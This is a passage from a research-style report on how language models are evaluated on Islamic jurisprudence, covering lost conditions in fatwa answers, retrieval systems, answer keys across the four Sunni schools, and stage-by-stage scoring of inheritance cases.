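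To check the judge model's marking, two experts in Islamic law separately marked 140 answers from the seven harder kinds of task, including the lists of conditions, without seeing the model's marks. The experts' agreement with each other, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.73 for the marks and 0.72 for hallucinations. The judge model's agreement with the experts on the marks was slightly higher, at 0.81 on average.

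That is good support for the marking in general. It is weaker support for the marking of conditions, because if the answers were spread evenly over the seven tasks, only about 20 would come from this one. The experts also used the same written rules as the judge model, so their agreement doesn't show that extra conditions are marked fairly under those rules.

### Ordinary questions, with no request for conditions

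The benchmark made the task easier by asking the models to list conditions. Believers usually ask only whether they may do something, so the model has to identify what else they need to know.

Omar Amer asked ChatGPT and Bard 30 such questions for a master's thesis at a Franco-Arab university in Mali. The questions ranged from prayer, alms and divorce to cryptocurrency and organ donation. Amer compared the answers with legal sources. The fullest account is a Bengali article in Prothom Alo, a Bangladeshi newspaper.

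One question was whether worshippers may combine two daily prayers when it rains. Shafi'is allow it for both the noon and afternoon pair and the sunset and night pair, Malikis and Hanbalis allow it only for the sunset and night pair, and Hanafis don't normally allow it. The model answered that combining prayers is lawful only during travel and during *hadana*, a family law term for the care of children after a separation. The answer left out rain, the circumstance in the question, and added one that has nothing to do with prayer.

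Another question was about a Muslim man marrying a Jewish or Christian woman, one of the "People of the Book". The model called the marriage completely forbidden and added that the wife would have no right to a dower or maintenance. The Qur'an permits marriage to chaste women from these communities and mentions their dower in the same verse. Some jurists have disagreed with the general permission, so "permitted" alone would be too simple, but the model's answer was much less accurate. It replaced a graded ruling with a flat ban and invented the loss of dower and maintenance.

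Bard's answer about paying alms through an app is a clearer example of omission. It correctly included the conditions that the app be trustworthy and that the money reach people entitled to it, but it left out the giver's intention, which acts of worship require.

An answer can also include a condition and still be incomplete. One model's answer to a question about a person with diabetes was that fasting is permissible if the person's health allows it. Prothom Alo calls this true but incomplete, because a scholar who looked at the patient's condition and the doctor's advice might forbid the fast. The answer leaves out that fasting could be a sin for a patient in danger.

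A model confused grade and validity in an answer about the *qunut*, a supplication that some worshippers add to the dawn prayer. Malikis and Shafi'is recommend it, while Hanafis and Hanbalis don't prescribe it there. The model called it an illegitimate innovation and said that it makes the prayer invalid, which none of the four schools holds.

The models did better when a rule had no relevant exception. ChatGPT correctly answered that interest stays forbidden whether a person or an AI system sets the rate.

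A second article, Prothom Alo's *যে ৫ কারণে এআই থেকে পাওয়া ‘মাসআলা’ গ্রহণ করা যাবে না*, cites an Al Jazeera report of 8 September 2026 and says that most of the answers were incomplete or wrong. It gives no error rate, and newspapers are likely to print the most striking examples. The models are also old. Google renamed Bard as Gemini in early 2024, so the answers probably date from before then, although the press covered them as news in late 2026. The examples therefore show which mistakes a model can make, but not how often current models make them.

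Holm, in *Ethical AI in Islamic Studies*, ran an even smaller test of three questions, one of which was whether Islamic law permits non-Muslims in a Muslim-majority country to drink alcohol. ChatGPT answered yes, under certain conditions. DeepSeek answered no and presented the ban as universal, though both cited the same medieval law book. Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, replied that it depends on national law, although the question was about Islamic law.

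Holm criticises ChatGPT and DeepSeek for simplifying the matter and leaving out dissenting views. This may be partly due to the prompt, which asked for "one short paragraph for a general reader". But many real users also want short answers, and a model that drops the conditions to save space still misleads them.

*LLMs and Islamic Fiqh* tested GPT-4 and ALLaM, a model built mainly for Arabic, on questions from Maliki sources. Both models struggled with rulings that depend on context, and their answers were sensitive to how the question was phrased. If rewording a question can change the ruling, one correct benchmark answer is weak evidence that the model will be right when a believer asks the question differently.

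### Conditions that disappear in a summary

A model can also drop a limit stated in the text it is given. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, had ten models summarise scientific texts and checked 4,900 summaries for conclusions broader than those in the originals. In an invented example, a trial finds that a drug lowered blood pressure in adults over 60, and the summary reads "the drug lowers blood pressure".

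Most of the models broadened the findings they summarised, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26 to 73% of cases. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with human-written ones and found that the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high for the models (95% confidence interval from about three to nearly eight times). Newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

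The news reports that shortened the Indonesian vaccine fatwa to "permitted" or "forbidden" dropped its limits in the same way.

The percentages don't apply to fatwas, however. A scientific paper often leaves its limits implicit, in the past tense or in a description of the patients, whereas a fatwa usually spells them out with words like "if" and "unless". Models may find explicit conditions easier to keep. But losing a condition does more damage in a ruling. A scientist may have good reason to think a drug also works in younger adults, but a reader of a fatwa can't assume that a permission extends beyond its conditions.

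No one appears to have repeated the experiment with fatwas. The closest study in subject is Aqib Jana's, which compares ChatGPT's fatwas on yoga with those of institutions and contemporary scholars (Jana (2026), in *Digital Authority and Islamic Legal Reasoning*). It doesn't test what a model keeps when it summarises a fatwa it has just read.

### Does it help to look up the text first?

In retrieval, a program searches a collection of texts for passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model, which writes the answer. This could help a great deal if models get conditions wrong because they have never seen the books. It also makes answering a kind of summarizing, so the model may drop conditions that are in the passage it was given.

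Bhatia and colleagues tested two forms of retrieval on their benchmark of short questions. In the plain form, the program finds the five Qur'anic verses closest to the question and gives them to the model. In the "agentic" form, the model chooses what to search for, reads particular verses and can search again. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | No retrieval | Plain retrieval | Agentic retrieval |
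|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, with extra training on Islamic material | 30.8 | 38.9 | 48.9 |
| Fanar-2-27B | 48.7 | 51.5 | 57.3 |

With agentic retrieval, the small Qwen model scored about the same as a model nearly seven times its size did without retrieval. But with retrieval, an average answer took 3.45 seconds instead of 0.52 and involved six searches or look-ups.

In one example, agentic retrieval made an answer more exact. The question was when the time for the dawn prayer begins, and the reference answer was "at true dawn". The Qwen model confused dawn with sunrise when it used plain retrieval. With agentic retrieval, it answered "true dawn", explained that this is when dawn becomes clearly distinct from the night, and cited a verse.

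The evidence on conditions is weaker than it appears from the scores. The benchmark has one short reference answer per question and leaves out disputed rulings. The judge model agreed with human markers on 79% of a sample of 200 answers, and the markers agreed only moderately with each other (kappa 0.51).

The collection also contains only the Qur'an, and most of the schools' conditions are in other texts. A search about Friday trade would find the verse behind the ban but not the exemption for travellers or the opinion that the sale is still valid, because these come from legal manuals. A model that relied on the verse alone could give a well-sourced answer that omits both.

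*Fanar-Sadiq* (Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a broader collection. The system sorts each question by type and sends it to a suitable tool. For a legal question, it retrieves documents and instructs the model to state the ruling's scope and assumptions, keep the ruling separate from the evidence, and cite each source. For an inheritance question, a conventional program calculates the shares. If the schools disagree, the program returns the competing results side by side.

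These instructions are meant to keep conditions from being lost. Abbas and colleagues tested the system on 2,000 Arabic fatwa questions, mostly about finance.

| Model or system | Correct fatwa answers |
|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 31.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.3% |
| Fanar-2-27B | 44.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.6% |
| GPT-5 | 63.6% |
| Fanar-Sadiq | 65.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.0% |

The full system scored about 21 points higher than Fanar-2-27B alone. The comparison changes the retrieved documents, the sorting, the instructions and the citation checks all at once, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from each. Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better without the system, so retrieval is not the only way to get a higher score.

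The figures also don't show whether the answers kept their conditions. The questions come from the SAHM project, whose marking instructions award separate points for conditions and exceptions. Abbas and colleagues instead had GPT-4.1 assign each answer one of SimpleQA's three marks, none of which shows whether the answer left out an exception.

Abbas and colleagues warn that the system may oversimplify when it summarises sources that disagree, and that users may overlook conditions or apply a summarised answer where it doesn't fit. Even an answer that keeps every condition may therefore be misapplied if the reader overlooks one. Users liked 77% of the 6,441 answers they rated, but a user who doesn't know that a condition is missing has no reason to mark the answer down.

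Holm also found an advantage for retrieval. Usul.ai, which searches libraries of Islamic texts before it answers, scored eight out of nine, ahead of DeepSeek with six, ChatGPT with four and Le Chat with two. Only Usul.ai gave both a general rule and a specific exception on alcohol, answering that non-Muslims are generally not permitted to drink but may do so in private. The test had only three questions and one marker, so the scores illustrate the advantage more than they measure it.

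Another approach is to search existing fatwas. IslamOnline reported that in July 2026 an official at Qatar's religious affairs ministry presented Fatwa Chat, a service that matches a user's question to a database of more than 400,000 approved fatwas and can pass new problems to a human scholar. Its reported 99% success rate measures user satisfaction, not accuracy. If such a service shows a fatwa in its original wording, it keeps the conditions, but the fatwa was written for someone else and the user has to judge whether the two situations match.

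Newer models may already do much better than the ones in these tests. GPT-5 answered almost twice as many of the fatwa questions correctly as GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. Nobody appears to have repeated the test on lists of conditions with models released in 2026. Only a fifth of the *IslamicLegalBench* questions are public, so newer models are unlikely to have seen most of them in training.

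## Can one answer key serve schools that grade the same act differently?

An answer key with one answer per question can serve several schools only where they agree, and whether they agree often depends on the wording of the question. One example is congregational prayer, in which Muslims perform the five daily prayers together behind a prayer leader. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, records it as a communal obligation for Shafi'is, recommended for Malikis and an individual obligation for Hanbalis. The table applies those three rulings to four questions about a man who is able to attend.

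| Question | Maliki | Shafi'i | Hanbali |
|---|---|---|---|
| May he pray in congregation? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is congregational prayer obligatory? | No | Yes, for the community | Yes, for him personally |
| Does he sin by praying alone while enough others attend? | No | No | Yes |
| Is his prayer valid if he prays alone? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If a test asked only whether the man may attend, the schools would all agree. If it asked whether congregational prayer is obligatory, Shafi'is would agree with Hanbalis but not Malikis. If it asked whether he sins by staying at home, Shafi'is would agree with Malikis but not Hanbalis. The schools also agree on whether a prayer performed alone is valid, because Hanbalis treat attendance as a duty but not as a condition of validity, as Badhib explains in *What Is the Ruling on Performing Prayer in Congregation (Salat Al-Jama’a)?*.

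Test designers can therefore create or hide disagreement without changing any of the rulings. A single answer key would look adequate on a benchmark made up mostly of "is it permitted?" questions.

### One word for two grades

*Wajib* and *fard* are separate grades for Hanafis but synonyms in the other schools, so two answers can match word for word and differ in meaning. "The noon prayer is *wajib*" is correct as a statement of Shafi'i law, but in Hanafi law it puts the noon prayer one grade too low, alongside the *witr* prayer. If the reference answer for the Shafi'i school is *fard* and a model answers *wajib*, the two mean the same thing, and a judge model would be mistaken to mark the answer wrong.

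"Wajib" and "fard" are interchangeable for someone who only wants to know whether they have to do something, which is why IslamQA.info's *Is There a Difference between Wajib and Fard?* calls the difference one of wording. But a Hanafi who asks whether denying a duty is unbelief needs to know which term applies to that duty.

Different words can also mean nearly the same thing. The scholar Faraz Rabbani writes that basic Hanafi manuals call congregational prayer either an emphatic practice of the Prophet or *wajib*, and that the difference is slight. On the five-grade scale, an emphatic practice is recommended and a *wajib* act is obligatory, so a judge model might treat the two terms as contradictory.

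A key can avoid both problems by stating the consequences next to the term, as in "*Wajib*: omitting it is a sin, denying it is not unbelief." A judge model then has much less to infer. FiqhQA's judge model received no such explanation.

### What IslamicMMLU asks

IslamicMMLU has 10,013 questions in Arabic, 4,000 of them about law. All the law questions come from one encyclopedia, al-Jaziri's *Jurisprudence According to the Four Schools*. Language models extracted 2,163 rulings on 797 topics from it. Another model checked the extractions against the text, passing 85%, sending 12% back for correction and rejecting 3%. GPT-5.1 then drafted the questions.

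| Type of question | Number | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling identification | 820 | Pick a named school's ruling |
| Multi-step reasoning | 810 | Combine several facts about a ruling |
| School preference | 800 | Pick one of four rulings, all of them correct |
| Parts of an act | 790 | Tell apart pillars, conditions of validity, conditions of obligation and recommended acts |
| Comparison | 780 | Identify where the schools agree or differ |

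Several of these question types go well beyond "permitted or forbidden". One multi-step question is about the exception to the Shafi'i ruling that writing on graves is disliked. The exception is a scholar's grave, where writing the name is recommended, so a correct answer depends on both a condition and a change of grade. A question on the parts of an act is about a Maliki who leaves out the intention when bathing for ritual purity, and it lists "valid with sin" and "invalid" as separate options. A comparison question is about how the schools differ over travellers shortening their prayers. All the schools allow it, but they class it variously as *wajib*, an emphatic practice or a concession.

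A professor of comparative jurisprudence at Al-Azhar University in Cairo reviewed 213 of the law questions, approving 207, asking for minor changes to three and rejecting three. Two of the rejected questions attributed a ruling to the wrong school. At the same rejection rate, about 56 questions in the whole set would be rejected. That is a good result for questions drafted by a model, though only one person reviewed them.

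### How the models did

On the 3,200 law questions with a single right answer, the 26 models scored between 45.2% (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and 89.1% (Gemini 3 Flash). Guessing would score 25%.

The results by question type are much more limited. On multi-step questions, Abdelaal and colleagues report 87.2% for frontier models and 41.1% for the weakest group. They give the top model's accuracy on comparison questions as 76.7%, the lowest for any type. Their detailed results conflict with that figure, showing 80.0% for Gemini 3 Flash and 82.9% for three other models. Nearly all the comparison scores in the detailed results are multiples of 1/35, which suggests that they come from about 35 questions, not 780. The paper gives no separate scores for the questions on pillars and conditions, so the published results don't show how well models know the conditions of a ruling.

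The scores by school are more complete. The table shows four of the models, with figures in per cent.

| Model | Hanafi | Maliki | Shafi'i | Hanbali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.7 | 88.9 | 92.2 | 87.1 |
| GPT-5 | 84.2 | 84.4 | 82.2 | 83.7 |
| GPT-4o | 75.9 | 76.9 | 78.3 | 83.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.9 | 70.4 | 72.2 | 79.2 |

GPT-4o's large Hanafi advantage on FiqhQA's English questions doesn't appear here. The advantage was also small on FiqhQA's Arabic questions, where Atif and colleagues report that 30% of GPT-4o's Hanafi answers and 26% of its Maliki answers were fully right. It may therefore be specific to English.

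### Questions with four right answers

The 800 questions on school preference don't name a school, and each option is one school's actual ruling. Abdelaal and colleagues count how often a model picks each school and treat an even split as showing no preference. A preference matters in practice because a Maliki who gets mostly Hanbali answers may adopt rulings that the Maliki school doesn't endorse.

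The design has a weakness in the case of a previously married woman who wants to marry without a guardian. Hanafis hold the marriage valid, while Malikis, Shafi'is and Hanbalis hold it invalid, so three of the four options amount to the same verdict. A model that can identify only the majority verdict has to choose among those three by their wording, so its choice reveals little about which school its answers favour.

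The reported results are also inconsistent. Gemini 3 Flash split its choices almost evenly, while GPT-5.1 picked the Hanbali option 35.6% of the time. Abdelaal and colleagues tested whether such splits could be due to chance using the chi-squared statistic, which rises as choices move away from an even split. They report that only Claude Opus 4.5, with a value of 16.06, still showed a significant preference after a correction for testing 26 models. But if GPT-5.1 picked the Hanbali option in 35.6% of 800 questions, its value would be at least 48. Either a figure is wrong or some figures cover fewer questions, so they are a poor basis for saying which models favour which school.

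A preference would also matter less if models could answer freely. Someone who asks about this marriage without naming a school needs to be told that the schools disagree or asked which one they follow, but the test's instructions allow only a single letter.

### What multiple choice can't test

Abdelaal and colleagues acknowledge that multiple choice measures whether a model recognises a ruling, not whether it would produce it unprompted. A model may pick "the grave of a scholar" from a list but not mention the exception when a user asks about writing on a headstone. In *Islamic Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, Mouhoub (2026) adds that the format doesn't measure the accuracy of citations, the faithfulness of the reasoning or the quality of the explanation.

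*IslamicTurathBench* (Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of the difference. It tested ten systems on seven fields of Islamic scholarship. They averaged 0.81 out of 1 on multiple-choice questions and 0.57 on open questions without a source passage. Lucky guesses explain only about a quarter of the gap, since correcting for them would lower the multiple-choice average to about 0.74. The two formats used different questions, so harder material in the open questions may explain some of the rest.

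### Naming the school, or accepting all of them

Gaben and colleagues name a source, author or school in an open question wherever recognised authorities give different answers, so that the question can be marked. One question is whether a woman may act as the agent in the divorce of her husband's other wife, "according to the stronger view in the Shāfiʿī school". For 32 of the 772 open questions, the key instead lists acceptable answers.

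Writing such keys is difficult. In an audit of items with suspicious scores, experts corrected 58 of the open questions (7.5%) but only 25 of the 2,276 multiple-choice questions (1.1%). The jurisprudence questions come from works in the Shafi'i tradition, so they hardly test whether a model can distinguish between the schools.

*SAHM*, the benchmark on Islamic finance, accepts answers from every school. It found significant disagreement between schools in 289 questions, or 14.4%. For these questions, the reference answers list the valid alternatives and the judge model accepts any legitimate ruling. Disagreement was more common in questions on the alms tax (22%), where schools calculate the amount differently, than in questions on interest (8%).

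Telling a judge model to accept legitimate rulings is fair to a model that follows a school the question writer didn't have in mind, but it can let a false attribution through. If a model attributes a Hanafi ruling to the Malikis, the judge may pass the answer because the ruling itself is legitimate. The judge may also pass an answer that combines one school's grade with another's conditions, although no school holds the resulting ruling.

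### What a reference answer should record

Both problems are easier to catch if the key has a separate record for each school and divides each ruling into fields. Eight fields cover the parts that have caused trouble so far: the act, the person it applies to, the school, the grade, the conditions, the exceptions, the validity and the source. The table shows these fields for congregational prayer.

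| Field | Hanafi record | Shafi'i record |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Performing the daily prayers in congregation, apart from the Friday prayer | The same |
| Person | Sane men who are able to attend | People who are free and resident |
| School | Hanafi | Shafi'i |
| Grade | Emphatic practice | Communal obligation; once enough people attend, emphatic practice for the rest |
| Conditions | At least two people; an adult leader; the follower intends to follow | At least two people; the leader may be a child old enough to understand; the follower intends to follow |
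| Exceptions | The sick, the lame and the very old need not attend | Anyone with a recognised excuse may stay away |
| Validity | A prayer performed alone is valid | A prayer performed alone is valid |
| Source | Al-Marghinani, *al-Hidaya*, 1/362 | Al-Shirbini, *Mughni al-Muhtaj* |

The entries on persons come from Islam and Ihsan, and the conditions come from *Salat al-Jama'ah*, a comparison of five schools' rules. The Hanafi volume and page come from Questions on Islam's *What is the decree on performing prayers in congregation according to madhhabs?* Badhib supplies the Shafi'i source but no page, so a reviewer would still have to find the passage.

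The Shafi'i grade shows why an answer key needs more than a label. Rabbani quotes the Shafi'i commentator al-Jamal, who explains that when enough people attend, the obligation is met but staying away is still disliked. If the key said only "communal obligation", a judge model would lack the information to grade the answer "he need not go, but it is disliked to stay away".

The school field needs to allow other entries, because not every ruling belongs to a school. Mouhoub recommends that an answer make clear whether it follows a particular school, a majority view or a contemporary fatwa body. The Indonesian vaccine ruling, for instance, would go under the council that issued it, with the date of the fatwa.

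Conditions can be recorded precisely enough for a program to apply them. Abdelwahab (2026), in *Computational Extraction of Legal Causes via al-Sabr wa al-Taqsim*, models dry ablution, the use of clean earth instead of water, with five yes-or-no facts:

dry ablution counts = impure AND prayer time has begun AND clean earth is available AND (no water OR a valid excuse)

Five yes-or-no facts make 32 combinations, and the formula is true for only three of them. A reference answer of "yes, it counts" would be wrong for the other 29, although the combinations aren't equally common in real life. A companion paper, *Theoretical Foundations of Computational Islamic Jurisprudence (Fiqh)* (Abdelwahab, 2026), also requires every ruling to follow from an identifiable rule whose premises match the question. A reviewer could use a key like that to see which premise an answer had missed. Neither paper tests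 this approach on language models.

Some benchmarks already hold much of this information. *IslamicLegalBench* records the source and school. IslamicMMLU goes further, with rulings extracted from al-Jaziri that include each school's position, its legal classification, its pillars and conditions, and the evidence for it. Most of the record therefore existed before anyone wrote a question, and converting the rulings to four-option questions discarded much of it.

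### "The Hanafis permit it"

A claim such as "the Hanafis permit X" can be checked against the school's manuals, but it may omit conditions on the ruling. Suppose a model tells a user that Hanafis permit people to follow a mosque's prayer leader from home. *Salat al-Jama'ah* reports that Hanafis consider the prayer valid if the house adjoins the mosque, only a wall separates them, and the worshipper knows what the leader is doing. They do not consider it valid to follow the leader if a road or a stream lies between the house and the mosque.

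A checker would accept the model's claim after finding the sentence about the wall but reject it after finding the one about the road. Neither verdict would be a mistake, because the claim is too vague to be true or false. A user who lives across the street and relies on the claim could perform an invalid prayer.

A full version would be: "Hanafis hold that a person at home may validly follow the leader if only a wall separates the house from the mosque and the leader's actions are known, but not across a road or stream." Now both sentences support the claim. The full version can also expose a false attribution because, unlike the short version, it distinguishes the Hanafi rule from the Maliki one. Malikis accept the prayer even across a road, as long as the worshipper can tell what the leader is doing, so a model that attributed this rule to Hanafis would contradict the manual.

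Even the full version doesn't grade the act. The rule concerns validity, and a valid prayer can be disliked or even sinful, so the model added "permit". Checking that word would require a second passage that grades the act. Until someone finds one, the grade field should stay empty, which is more accurate than "permissible".

### Disagreement within a school, and change over time

A jurist could object that even one record per school is too simple. The person who wrote to Rabbani had read that Abu Hanifa and other early Hanafis considered congregational prayer a communal obligation, while later Hanafis called it an emphatic practice or *wajib*. He or she asked whether a Hanafi may follow the earlier view. The questioner reports that the jurist al-Karkhi favoured emphatic practice, while Rabbani reports that he favoured communal obligation.

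Rabbani's reply also explains that the school ranks its own opinions, and that the scholars who do the ranking did not rely on the communal-obligation view. He adds that attendance can be a communal obligation and a personal emphatic practice at once, so the two grades don't always conflict. A record can therefore list more than one view, each with the jurists who hold it and its standing in the school. FiqhQA has only one reference answer per school. In one experiment, Atif and colleagues told models to mention any disagreement inside the school, but the judge model often had nothing to check such a remark against.

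Rabbani also warns against taking a school's position from books outside that school. IslamicMMLU and FiqhQA both rely on works that compare four schools, and comparative works can conflict. According to *Salat al-Jama'ah*, most Shafi'is hold that congregational prayer is strongly recommended and not an obligation of either kind. IslamicMMLU would mark that answer wrong because its key has "communal obligation". Badhib agrees with the key and cites a Shafi'i manual, so the key's answer is better supported. But a reviewer can settle such a conflict only if the key includes its source.

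The other part of the objection is that written records fix in place a tradition that is still changing. Scholars keep issuing new fatwas, such as the Singapore committee's decision to allow Friday prayers at a time that Shafi'i manuals reject. Abdelwahab includes a test for when a record is out of date. The rules stand if the listed facts can describe a new case, but if the case depends on a fact that isn't listed, the model has failed and someone must rebuild it.

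Recording the date and source of each ruling also helps. The record then shows only that a particular book or body held the ruling at a particular time, and a later fatwa can have its own record beside it. A "permitted" label with no date or source goes out of date just as quickly, and reviewers can't find out why.

This reply only partly answers the objection, because somebody still has to decide which opinions to record and which one to rank first. Abdelaal and colleagues concede that relying on one encyclopedia leaves out minority opinions, regional variations and new legal reasoning. If developers trained models against a key with the same gaps, the training would not reward the models for mentioning the missing opinions, however carefully the key dated the others.

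## How could a partly correct answer be scored?

A marker can score the parts of a ruling separately, so that an answer with the right grade but a missing condition gets credit only for the grade. FiqhQA's three-level rating can't do this, because it gives every partly right answer the same mark. *SAHM*, a 2026 benchmark on Islamic finance, divides ten points among the parts of a fatwa, and another 2026 benchmark scores each stage of the calculation in inheritance cases. Neither measures how far a wrong grade is from the right one, but a marker can use the rewards and punishments that define the five grades to measure this.

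### Points for the parts of a fatwa

*SAHM*'s judge model compares each answer with a reference fatwa and awards points on five criteria.

| What the judge model looks for | Points |
|---|---|
| The same core ruling, with its key justification | 4 |
| Conditions, exceptions and other limits that affect the ruling | 2 |
| No errors of doctrine or fact that would change the fatwa | 2 |
| Clear Arabic | 1 |
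| A direct answer in a form suited to a fatwa | 1 |

The judge model also answers six yes-or-no questions that serve as warnings, such as whether the answer contradicts the reference ruling, omits a critical condition or cites invented sources. The instructions don't tie these warnings to the score, so an answer with the right ruling and reasons but no conditions could get a warning and still score eight out of ten, unless the judge model also took points off for a misleading generalisation.

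An answer that said just "it is forbidden" would score lower. The instructions suggest giving such answers 0 or 1 of the four points for the core ruling, because they lack a justification. SAHM therefore deducts more for a missing reason than for a missing exception, although a missing exception is more likely to mislead someone who acts on the answer.

GPT-5 averaged 8.05 on the fatwa questions. A model could reach that average by getting every ruling and reason right and dropping every condition, or by giving complete answers to most questions and wrong ones to the rest. The leaderboard shows only the totals, so a reader can't tell which is closer to what GPT-5 did.

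The table compares the scores some models received from two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash (the main judge) and GPT-4o. It also shows how often the models chose the right option in a multiple-choice version of the fatwa questions.

| Model | Multiple choice | Points from Gemini 2.5 Flash | Points from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90% | 9.17 | 9.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92% | 8.79 | 9.18 |
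| GPT-4o | 88% | 6.50 | 8.04 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85% | 5.37 | 6.30 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81% | 5.18 | 7.35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85% | 4.74 | 2.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 1.38 | 0.71 |

Marking answers out of ten separates models with similar multiple-choice scores. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-4o are four percentage points apart when they choose from options, but more than two points out of ten apart when Gemini 2.5 Flash marks answers they write themselves.

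Two experts marked 200 answers with the same instructions, and their average scores correlated closely with Gemini 2.5 Flash's (0.92, where 1 is perfect). The typical gap was about 0.6 points. Only some of the answers were fatwas, because the sample also covered two other kinds of question.

A finer scale gives markers more places to disagree, which is an argument for keeping to two or three marks. The experts' agreement with each other, on scores rounded to whole points, was 0.84, higher than the 0.73 that experts reached with the four marks of *IslamicLegalBench*. The questions and markers were different, though, so this is only weak evidence that a finer scale doesn't reduce agreement. The differences between the two judge models are more concerning. Compared with Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o scored Gemma 3 27B 2.2 points higher and Llama 3.1 70B 2.5 points lower, so a two-point gap means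 little if different judge models awarded the scores. SAHM describes the rankings as preserved, and the best and worst models did stay in their groups, but Llama 3.1 70B fell from seventh to eleventh of the 13 models that had no extra training on SAHM.

### Scoring an inheritance case stage by stage

Answers to inheritance cases are well suited to scoring in parts because jurists solve each case in a fixed order. They work out which relatives inherit and which are blocked by a closer relative, assign each heir a share, check whether the shares add up to the whole estate, and calculate what each heir receives.

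QIAS, a competition for language models, tested Islamic inheritance problems with multiple choice in 2025. Models picked one of six options and their reasoning wasn't checked, so the next edition asked for the full solution (QIAS 2026, 2025). Bouchekif, Gaben and colleagues (2026) supplied its cases and scoring method in *MAWARITH*. They generated 12,500 cases with an online inheritance calculator, had experts in Islamic studies add explanations, and kept 500 cases for testing.

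The heirs' shares don't always add up to the whole estate. Suppose a mother is due 1/6 and a daughter 1/2, and no other heir takes the remainder. The leftover third is divided between them in proportion to their shares, so they end up with 1/4 and 3/4. If the shares add up to more than the estate, every heir's share shrinks in proportion. A model has to work out which adjustment a case needs, if any.

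The scoring method, called MIR-E, combines four stages:

score = 0.30 × heirs + 0.30 × initial shares + 0.10 × adjustment + 0.30 × final shares

The method scores the list of heirs with F1, which here is twice the number of heirs that the model and the reference have in common, divided by the combined length of their two lists. F1 falls if the model leaves out an heir or adds someone who should not inherit. The method then multiplies F1 by the proportion of the common heirs whose number is right (three sisters rather than two, for example). For the two share stages, it measures how many heirs get the right fraction. The adjustment earns credit only if the heirs and initial shares are completely right, because they determine whether an adjustment is needed.

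In one test case, someone dies leaving a mother, a father, four maternal half-sisters and some more distant relatives. Only the parents inherit, because the father blocks the others. The Qur'an gives the mother a third if there are no children, but the same verse reduces this to a sixth if the deceased had siblings. The majority view is that siblings count even if they inherit nothing, so the mother gets 1/6 and the father 5/6. Some models cited the one-third rule but missed the exception for siblings, and gave the mother 1/3 and the father 2/3.

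That answer would get zero if it were marked simply right or wrong. MIR-E gives it 0.30, all for identifying the correct heirs, so the stage scores show that the model went wrong in applying the rule on shares. Mouhoub prefers scoring by stages because a model can write a convincing explanation with a legal or arithmetical mistake in the middle.

Partial credit can also make a weak model look better than it is. The table compares each model's MIR-E score with the percentage of the 500 test cases in which it got the heirs, the initial shares and the adjustment all correct. These percentages are calculated from the published counts.

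| Model | MIR-E score | Cases with all three stages right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.90 | 74% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.44 | 11% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.39 | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.39 | 5% |
| Fanar-Sadiq | 0.37 | 7% |
| Fanar-C-2-27B | 0.33 | 2% |

Qwen3-32B's MIR-E score is about half that of Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it gets only about a seventh as many cases correct through the final calculation. The number of fully correct cases matters more to a family dividing an estate, because they need the whole answer to be right. The MIR-E score is more useful to a developer, who can see that a model is making progress before it can solve whole cases.

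The stage scores also show what kind of mistake to work on. Across five models, Bouchekif and colleagues counted 2,405 cases where a model let an ineligible relative inherit and 1,232 where it wrongly excluded an heir. Llama 3.3, for example, sometimes gave shares to brothers and uncles even though the deceased had a son, who blocks them. GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, wrongly excluded heirs slightly more often than they included ineligible relatives.

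As published, the formula also counts an initial share as correct if it is within 0.1 of the right fraction, so a quarter of the estate is accepted for an heir who is owed a sixth.

Sixteen teams took part in the final phase of the 2026 competition, according to *QIAS 2026* (Bouchekif, Eltanbouly and colleagues, 2026). The winner scored 0.935 with a small model that looked up similar questions and answers before solving each case. The runner-up scored 0.931 with a language model that extracted the heirs from the text and a conventional program that applied the rules. Bouchekif and colleagues acknowledge that the test follows only the majority opinion and that MIR-E doesn't fully measure whether an explanation is clear or useful.

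### Who chooses the weights?

The winning team's paper, *CVPD at QIAS 2026* (2026), describes MIR-E differently. It lists five stages, with weights of 0.30 for the heirs, 0.20 for the blocked relatives, 0.20 for the initial shares, 0.10 for the adjustment and 0.20 for the final shares. The answer that gave the mother a third had the right heirs and blocked relatives, so it would score at least 0.50 under these weights, compared with 0.30 under the other description.

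The weights in any scheme of this kind are partly juristic judgements, so a mathematician can't say which figure is right. The weights depend on whether one thinks it is worse to include the wrong people or to give the right people the wrong amounts, and a jurist might have views on that which a programmer lacks.

Publishing the score for each stage largely answers this objection, since readers who disagree with the weights can apply their own. Researchers can also recompute a ranking under several plausible sets of weights, and they should report whether the leading model changes. If the same model leads under all of them, the choice of weights hardly matters.

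### How far apart are two grades?

A wrong grade can be close to the correct one or its opposite. Four consequences define each grade: reward and punishment for doing the act, and reward and punishment for omitting it. A scorer could measure the distance between two grades by counting the consequences on which they differ, though this is an illustration and not a published method.

Neighbouring grades differ on one consequence, while obligatory and forbidden differ on all four. A wrong grade earns one point minus a quarter point for each consequence on which it differs from the correct grade.

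Believers usually care more about punishment than about a missed reward, so the last two columns of the table count each difference in punishment three times. This makes the largest distance eight.

| Grades confused | Distance | Credit | Distance with punishment counted three times | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obligatory and recommended | 1 | 0.75 | 3 | 0.63 |
| Recommended and permissible | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.88 |
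| Permissible and disliked | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.88 |
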